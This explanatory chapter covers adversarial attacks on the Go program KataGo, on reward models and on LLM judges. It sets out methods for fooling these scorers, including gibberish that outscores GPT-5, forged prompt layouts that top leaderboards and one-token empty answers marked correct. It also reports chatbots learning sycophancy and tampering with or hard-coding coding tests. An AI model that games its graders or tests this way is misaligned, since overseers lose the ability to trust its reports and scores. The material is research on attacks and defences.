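In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack, which had won 91 percent of its games, won none of 200, and that ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary for 293 GPU-days, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The new adversary built a larger, oblong ring and achieved the 75 and 56 percent win rates in the table. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save money.

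Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, instead of choosing positions by hand. They then trained the adversary against the retrained KataGo and repeated the cycle nine times.

| Round | Repairing KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the next adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits per move KataGo used while the adversary trained |
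|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each repair was quick, and with a moderate amount of search the final program beat all eight adversaries it had trained against. A ninth, which it had not trained against, won 42 percent of games even when the program used 65,536 visits per move. All nine used rings, varying their size, their place on the board and the shape of the group inside. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others, but the program had to learn many of the variations separately.

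A real attacker would not have access to the eight intermediate versions, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final program alone, starting from an early attacker that had not yet discovered rings. It still found a ring, and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Further training had stopped helping. A second such adversary won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

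The repairs seem to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo, which had none of this training, won 66 percent of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits.

KataGo's standard network is *convolutional*, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, and it reached about the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

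The transformer had the same weakness. The original ring adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. In total, training the retrained adversary took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer, but most of that went into the earlier attack on KataGo. The retraining took 409 GPU-days. These results show that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, but they are weaker evidence about how a transformer with as much training as KataGo would do.

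Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two and trained the network on a million games by strong human players. They had it play the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent against a purely convolutional network with the same training. The mixed network evidently judged rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against it. Earlier repairs to KataGo also looked good until someone retrained the adversary against them.

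### A few bugs or a long supply of gaps

These results could mean either that KataGo has a few bugs that further training will remove, or that a program trained this way has so many gaps that closing some just leads the adversary to exploit others.

Several findings favour the first reading. Apart from passing and gifts, every successful attack involved rings, even when the adversary started from a version that did not use them. There is also a hint that the fault is in a specific part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, where only one position had a complete ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

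Attacks also became harder in some respects. The original adversary won 72 percent of games against the unrepaired KataGo at ten million visits, while the ninth adversary won 42 percent against the repaired program at 65,536 visits. In the middle rounds, adversaries often failed to progress beyond opponents that used very little search. Tseng and colleagues doubt that those versions of KataGo were especially secure, because the ninth adversary later beat all of them. They suspect that the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack. Even so, not knowing how long it will take to find a successful attack, or whether one will be found, is a real deterrent.

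KataGo's own training gives less sign of steady progress after the first repair:

| KataGo network | Further training of the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 2,223, from scratch | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% |

The last two adversaries started from the one trained against the May 2023 network, so they kept what it had learned. The adversaries also trained in different ways, and chance matters a great deal, so the figures do not show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. At high search, the last adversary did better against the December 2023 network than the adversary trained for that network, at 35 percent compared with 27, possibly because the earlier one had settled on a narrow version of the attack. But if each repair were removing a large part of a small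 problem, a new attack should have become noticeably harder to find by May 2024.

The gift attack is the best evidence for the second reading because it does not involve circular groups. Wang and colleagues also found that an attack trained against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later versions, and that their final attack worked poorly against the early version. This suggests that training removed some weaknesses and introduced or left others.

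The evidence fits something between the two readings. KataGo seems to have few broad types of weakness that an adversary can find with little compute, but the circular-group weakness has many variations, and training on some of them does not teach the network the general rule. Whether more training would eventually cover the variations depends largely on how much compute it takes to find them. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days on repairs and 5,114 on new attacks, about 18 times as much. They suggest that faster ways of generating attacks would let a defender train against many more of them, but faster methods would also help attackers.

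They also propose training against a varied population of opponents. Another option is to keep updating the program while attackers study it, much as Libratus added new bet sizes each night. Their experiments did not test either approach against the ring attack.

### Newer versions of KataGo

The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers released the first of a larger and stronger series that month, but it would not run in the researchers' software without further engineering. According to KataGo's training site, a still larger network followed in April 2026. KataGo has since also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better reading might help KataGo judge circular groups, but it was already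 far stronger than any human when it first lost to attacks that used them.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start in the second game. That is a substantial advantage at this level, so the result is little evidence of how KataGo now handles rings. Pelrine, by contrast, won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

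## Reward models that score nonsense above good answers

KataGo's misjudgments eventually showed up as lost games, but only another judgment can reveal that a reward model has misjudged a chatbot's answer. Developers also train chatbots to earn the highest scores they can, so training acts as a search for the reward model's errors even when nobody intends it to.

### Learning from pairs of answers

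A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Its developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training reduces a quantity known as the *loss*, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the preferred answer's lead into the probability that a person would prefer it, as in the earlier formula. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two, and training changes the model more to correct the second case.

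The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Because the loss covers only answers that people compared, a page of random symbols falls in the reward model's neglected region, and the model scores it using whatever features it learned from ordinary answers. There seems to be little reason to pay people to compare answers that no sensible chatbot would write until something starts producing them.

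### A charge for moving away from familiar answers

Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained only to raise the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting model's behaviour:

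objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over possible texts, and β sets the size of the charge. In practice, developers often charge the policy for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes:

charge = β × (log of the policy's probability − log of the starting model's probability)

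If the policy gives a token a 50 percent chance and the starting model gave it 5 percent, the penalty is about 2.3β. For a token that the policy is almost certain to write but the starting model gave one chance in 100,000, the penalty is about 11.5β. With β at 0.01, an answer made of 2,048 such tokens would lose about 236 points.

If the reward model were accurate everywhere, the KL penalty would mostly keep the chatbot from giving better answers. Developers accept that drawback because they trust the scores only for answers close to the starting model's, which resemble the ones people compared. Unlike a poker program's list of bets, a KL penalty does not show where the gaps are. It is evidence that developers knew about this type of error, but not that they had considered any particular one.

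The penalty does not constrain an outside adversary, because it is part of the chatbot's training and not part of the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate answers while a chatbot is in use. Someone who can submit text to such a system can write anything that scores well, however unlikely a chatbot would be to write it.

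### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those smaller models, and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

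They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The gain is gone by d = 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up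 to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep raising the score of answers that are already far too long. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. Simple measurement noise cannot explain the fall, because if a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores still raises true quality on average. The increase is smaller than the scores suggest, and is half as large when quality and noise have equal variance.

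The KL penalty gave no measurable protection in these experiments. At a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found much the same reward hacking at every penalty size when a policy trained against a language model judge. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy learned to cheat a faulty grader of coding tasks. A heavier penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing useful change, since the policy's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

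Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves do not account for adversarial manipulation. They did not expect their policies to be capable of actively manipulating the reward model, and wrote that the curves might not hold for systems that are. In their tests, a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes. The curves fit an outside adversary even less well, because an adversary can look for answers that combine a high score with low quality, whereas a policy in training seeks high scores and loses quality as a side effect.

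Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. If they do this k times at equal intervals, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the true reward at the end is higher by b × d × log k, under some simplifying assumptions. Four updates therefore give twice the benefit of two, and sixteen give four times the benefit. This method suits a chatbot in training because the reward model needs to be accurate only on the answers the chatbot currently gives. It offers less protection to a finished reward model to which outsiders can send any text.

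### Searching for disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, trained a language model to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly. To identify these answers without paying people to read them, their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a check. The two reward models should roughly agree where both had plenty of training data, but elsewhere they may make different mistakes.

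Call the target's score r₁ and the second model's score r₂, both rescaled so that ordinary answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward for an answer is

r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt

r₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker must satisfy the target before anything else counts. The weight λ is normally greater than 1. The table shows why, using invented scores and a λ of 10.

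| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Plain difference, r₁ − r₂ | Attacker's reward, r₁ − 10r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| Both like it, the target much more | 5 | 2 | 3 | −15 |
| Only the target likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

The plain difference is the same for the last two answers, although the middle one is probably good. With the heavier weight, the attacker gets the most reward for answers that the second model scores very low. Finally, Bukharin and colleagues keep only the answers on which the two models' scores differ far more than they do on ordinary answers.

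They first tested the method in a synthetic setting like Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They counted an answer as a strict success when the target scored it above average but the 70-billion-parameter model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. When they gave both reward models equal weight, the success rate on training prompts fell from 93 percent to 16 percent, and without the threshold on r₁ it fell to zero.

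Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times its best length, produced strict successes on only 1 percent of test prompts. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Optimizing for a high score rarely led to the terrible answers that a direct search found every time, which supports Gao and colleagues' warning.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large public reward models. The table shows how often each judge preferred the other answer when the reward model scored the attack higher.

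| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judgments are the best evidence, though they cover only about 50 pairs for each model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that attacks may also fool DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, which are language models, and this could explain the 24 percent. Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model favored long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so an adversary would probably need access to the scores of the model it wants to fool.

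Nvidia developed both Nemotron models and found these gaps by attacking them. There is no sign that anyone had considered unpunctuated answers or repeated prompts beforehand.

### Why disagreement tracked quality only on attacks

One way to use a second reward model in training a chatbot is to subtract its disagreement with the first from the score, so that the chatbot avoids doubtful answers. But Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and true quality on ordinary answers. On Adv-RM's attacks the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer.

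Two reward models trained on the same comparisons score ordinary answers slightly differently for accidental reasons, such as the order of the training data. Either model may give the higher score, and the size of the gap tells us little about the answer. On attacks, the target model's score is always fairly high, so a wide gap means the second model's score is low. The second model's score is a rough guide to quality because that model was also trained on comparisons that reflect quality.

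Subtracting disagreement may therefore mostly add noise while the chatbot's answers resemble those the reward models were trained on, but looking for extreme disagreement is a good way to find attacks. This search cannot reveal mistakes that both reward models share. If the people who compared answers consistently favoured flattery, for example, both models would probably learn to favour it too.

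### Retraining on a thousand attacks

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues turn each attack into a training pair, with an above-average answer from the starting model as the preferred answer and the attack as the rejected one. The pairs need no human labels, because the attack succeeds so often that these automatic labels are nearly always right. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new attacker against it and repeat the process.

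After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. A chatbot could also train against the repaired reward model for up to three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared (two to three times in the tests on real preference data). The chatbot's best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that developers had more room for error in deciding when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

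Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting chatbots worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar, so the reward model learned their peculiarities instead of a general pattern. KataGo had a similar problem with rings.

### Nonsense that outscored GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a chatbot and mostly explores readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) widened the search. Its attacker also starts as a chatbot, but a fixed substitution turns everything it writes into nonsense before the reward model scores it. The attacker then learns by trial and error, with no KL penalty, which of its outputs become high-scoring nonsense. It needs the target's scores, but no second reward model and no access to the target's internals.

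The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The experiment tested two substitutions on 100 prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Nonsense from the second substitution, before the search | −18.2 | 1% |
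| Nonsense from the first substitution, after the search | 33.6 | 98% |
| Nonsense from the second substitution, after the search | 43.8 | 100% |

When the request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning text was repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. On average, such nonsense scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the formula that links scores to preferences, that gap implies about a four-in-a-trillion chance that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

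A second reward model, built on the language model Qwen, failed in the same way. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 8.1 and random tokens −7.9. The two kinds of optimised nonsense averaged 16.9 and 14.8, and both outscored GPT-5's answers at least 93 percent of the time.

### Unfamiliar text is not enough

The reward model does not simply give arbitrary scores to text unlike its training data. The random tokens were as unfamiliar as any text could be, yet none of them outscored GPT-5. Scrambled text from the untrained attacker scored even lower. Zhang and colleagues kept the substitution fixed throughout, so the rise from −18.2 to 43.8 came entirely from what the attacker learned.

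The reward model evidently scores most nonsense correctly and fails on a tiny fraction. Even with a vocabulary of only 100,000 tokens, there are more than 10^10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so high-scoring nonsense can be far too rare for random sampling to find and still be plentiful enough for a guided search. Similarly, the simulated runner coped with random opponents but not with one trained against it.

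Testing a reward model on random or slightly altered text can make it look much safer than it is. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) runs two separate tests on *process reward models*, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. It first alters solutions without trying to raise their score, then uses an optimiser to find additions that raise the score of flawed reasoning.

The high scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the nonsense from the first substitution to 1,792 tokens, it scored only about 7 on average, well below GPT-5. The last 256 tokens raised the score above 30. A length limit might stop these attacks, but the attacker had trained on answers of up to 2,048 tokens and might find shorter ones if trained with a tighter limit.

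A chatbot would be unlikely to learn to write such text in ordinary training, which includes a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the penalty for 2,048 very unlikely tokens was 236 points, about nine times the nonsense's lead over GPT-5. The gibberish study is therefore mainly evidence about outsiders and about training without a KL penalty.

### Training against several kinds of attack at once

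Repairs published in 2026 differ mainly in which part of the process they change. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, retrain the reward model against several kinds of attack. They treat reward models and the programs that rank search results as the same kind of system, because both score texts and an attack on either succeeds by making a worse text score above a better one.

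For some attacks, such as spelling errors and inserted sentences, they create an altered copy of each answer during training and add a penalty:

penalty = w × max(0, r(altered answer) − r(original answer))²

The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score, and w sets the penalty's weight. The method combines this penalty with small disturbances to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. To test the result, an automatic search edited a rejected answer for up to 512 rounds, stopping early if it outscored the preferred one.

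| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled, repeated or reordered words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's internals | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| Insertion of an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

(Failed attacks count as 512 edits. For inserted sentences, any rise in the score counts as a success.)

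The combined training made every attack harder and lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9 percent. But attacks that swapped in plausible words still succeeded almost every time. Tamber and colleagues had not trained against those attacks directly, and across the models they studied, protection against edits often did not extend to inserted text. They stress that no method was perfectly robust to any attack.

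Repairing the reward models also slightly improved the chatbots trained with them. In comparisons judged by a language model, these chatbots beat ones trained with the ordinary reward model by 46 percent to 43 with a light KL penalty and by 46 to 40 with a heavier one, and the rest were ties. These chatbots also stayed closer to the starting model.

### Auditing the reward model's internal activity

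Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model alone and train a second network to notice when something is exploiting it. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high scores without detection. The other network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. They train together, so the Auditor keeps meeting new tricks. During the chatbot's training, the Auditor then reduces suspicious scores:

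adjusted score = r × A^γ

With γ = 2, a typical genuine answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its score, while a typical exploit with A = 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether internal activity contains information that the score lacks. They took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave the genuine answers an average of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21.

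The table shows results for chatbots built on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating includes tampering with a program's tests or hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 45 | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 68% | 79 | 57% |
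| KL penalty | 54% | 70 | 44% |
| Adv-RM | 48% | 73 | 36% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43% | 70 | 32% |
| Auditor | 36% | 79 | 18% |

The KL penalty reduced sycophancy but made the model considerably less helpful, while the Auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Adv-RM did less well on these problems, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to its failure to detect biases that both reward models have learned.

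They also argue that a chatbot can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, while the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. This overstates the difference, because they freeze the Auditor too before the chatbot's training begins. By then the Auditor has been trained against a Hacker, but they did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, which is the kind of test that several repairs to KataGo failed. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or excessive length did little better than chance at detecting cheating on code. A KL penalty also kept the Hacker's output close to natural language, so the Auditor never encountered gibberish like that found by Zhang and colleagues.

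### Editing the last step of the score

A cheaper repair changes only the last step of the reward model's calculation. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. The weights w are the *reward head*. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, adjust them as follows:

1. They collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a sound one.
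2. For each type of flaw, they subtract the sound answers' numbers from the flawed answers' numbers and average the differences. The result is a direction that leads from sound answers to flawed ones.
3. They reduce the part of w that points in these directions: new w = w − αPw, where P picks out that part and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose h has just two numbers, accuracy and polish, with weights of 2 and 1. A sound answer with accuracy 3 and polish 1 scores 7, and a flawed one with accuracy 2 and polish 4 scores 8. An edit with α = 1 changes the weights to 2.1 and 0.7, and both answers score 7. At α = 1.25, the weights are 2.125 and 0.625, so the sound answer scores 7 and the flawed one scores 6.75. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for all eight reward models they edited.

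They tested the edit on RewardHackBench, their collection of 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed, covering 13 types of flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers helped write the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw while keeping the length about the same. Before editing, the eight models preferred the sound answer in 68 to 84 percent of the test pairs. Some did much worse on particular flaws. One model preferred the sound answer only 21 percent of the time when the flawed one left out necessary caveats.

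Liu and colleagues report that editing raised the rate on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average, although the figures in their table average about 24. On other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse. The edit needs no further training, so a developer could repeat it quickly for each new flaw, but someone has to identify the flaw first. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot trained with an edited reward model, or an attacker searching against one, would find other flaws.

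### What a failed attack can establish

Adv-RM's attack stopped working after Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward models twice. A year later, Zhang and colleagues used a different search to find nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers. They attacked two Skywork models, not the ones Bukharin and colleagues had retrained, so their result doesn't show that the retraining failed. The retrained models might resist gibberish, perhaps because some of the attacks they were trained on were already close to it, or they might fail completely.

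The gibberish study shows that a repaired model's success against one kind of search is only weak evidence that it would withstand a wider search. Bukharin and colleagues made their test demanding by training a new attacker after each repair instead of reusing old attacks. But every attacker started from readable text and relied on disagreement with a second model. The last attacker's failure could mean either that few errors remained or that this method could no longer reach them. The amount of searching also matters. Tamber and colleagues found that their models looked misleadingly robust when an attack had fewer attempts.

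The most direct test would be to run the gibberish search against reward models repaired by each of these methods. None of the studies did this, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on their own examples to future work. A developer may not need to repair the reward model to stop gibberish, because a separate program could reject text to which an ordinary language model assigns extremely low probability. This would impose something like a KL penalty on outsiders too. The filter would not catch a fluent answer that flatters the user or leaves out a necessary caveat, and an adversary who knew about it could search for high-scoring answers that pass it.

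## AI graders and shared training runs

A general-purpose language model can grade answers without the human comparisons that a reward model needs. A developer gives the model grading instructions, a question and an answer, and asks it to grade the answer. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. Many of the answers it grades come from people or organizations that benefit from a high grade, such as a company that wants its chatbot to top a leaderboard.

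### How judges work and how researchers test them

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI judge can score one answer, choose between two or rank several. Leaderboards use judges because human votes take weeks to collect. Developers also use judges to check answers during training. The judge reads a question, the correct answer and the answer from the model in training, then replies yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A fixed rule would miss many correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

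The judge receives its instructions, the question and the answers as one continuous text, so anyone who writes an answer also writes part of the judge's input.

Researchers mostly validate AI judges by measuring how often they agree with people. Al Masoud and colleagues found that earlier surveys of judges mentioned attacks only briefly, if at all. The largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. It measured agreement with reference labels, consistency when a judge repeats a task, and bias towards longer answers or whichever answer comes first. It did not include answers written to fool the judge.

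Norman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for a judge that always agrees with people and 0 for one that agrees only as often as chance would predict. If a judge agrees with people 85 percent of the time and chance alone would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.70.

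Good overall agreement can hide weak spots even when every answer is sincere. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a judge that passed their overall checks on 485 items. With a strict grading prompt, it picked the better answer in only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

### A constant answer that topped the leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that returns the same text for every question. A person would never prefer that text to a real answer. The researchers assumed that a cheater could query the judge, a version of GPT-4, but could not see its internals or the leaderboard's questions.

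They first tried constant answers that praised themselves or asked for a high grade. These won less than 1 percent of comparisons on the leaderboard AlpacaEval 2.0. They then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge mistook a forged question and forged, empty answers for the real ones. This worked whether the judge saw the constant answer first or second.

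Finally, they added a prefix and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to pick the constant answer. They ran this search on public questions from another source, and the prefix also worked on the leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant answer with forged layout | With searched prefix added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
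| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval's designers knew that their judge favoured long answers, and added the length adjustment to correct for this. Because the cheat's constant answer was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9 percent. There is no sign that the designers had considered an answer that rewrites the comparison given to the judge.

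Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to keep the real instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, an answer found by searching on the reworded versions still won 92.1 percent of comparisons under the official instructions. The second was a filter for improbable text, like the one that might stop gibberish from fooling a reward model. They set its threshold to pass everything GPT-4 had written for the leaderboard, and the forged layout also passed because it consists mostly of ordinary words and formatting.

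### Empty answers that pass as correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the model began to write answers of fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a stock phrase of the sort that introduces a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking it correct. Optimisation had exposed this flaw in the judge without any attacker, but anyone who knew the phrase could now exploit it deliberately.

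Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such answers on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Some were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and the others were stock openings in several languages. None contained a solution, and the judge always had the correct answer. The table compares how often judges accepted these answers with how well they agreed with people when grading 500 sincere answers.

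| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a checker | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

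Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty answers. A test on sincere answers could not have distinguished the two models. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4 percent of empty answers on average, with a worst case of 57.7 percent, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0 percent, with a worst case of 37.3 percent.

The last row of the table shows the fix. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as incorrect. They trained a new checker on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data, so the checker had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples, though, and the first-sentence examples mainly reduced the worst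 cases.

Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before each verdict and took a majority vote of five attempts, but this did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better in mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6 percent to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. It helped far less on general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

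### Whether the repair held

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for new empty answers automatically. Their method follows a judge's predictions of what text comes next, so it finds short strings that a model in training might write. They ran it on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string worked on more than 90 percent of questions. An attacker with a single try would do much worse, since the typical string worked on about 30 percent.

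Zhao's repaired checker accepted at least one new string on only 2 to 10 percent of questions, depending on the question set, compared with almost none for the original ten answers. It accepted none of the strings when they followed a complete but wrong solution. But the strings came from searches against other judges, and a search aimed at this checker might find strings that fool it more often.

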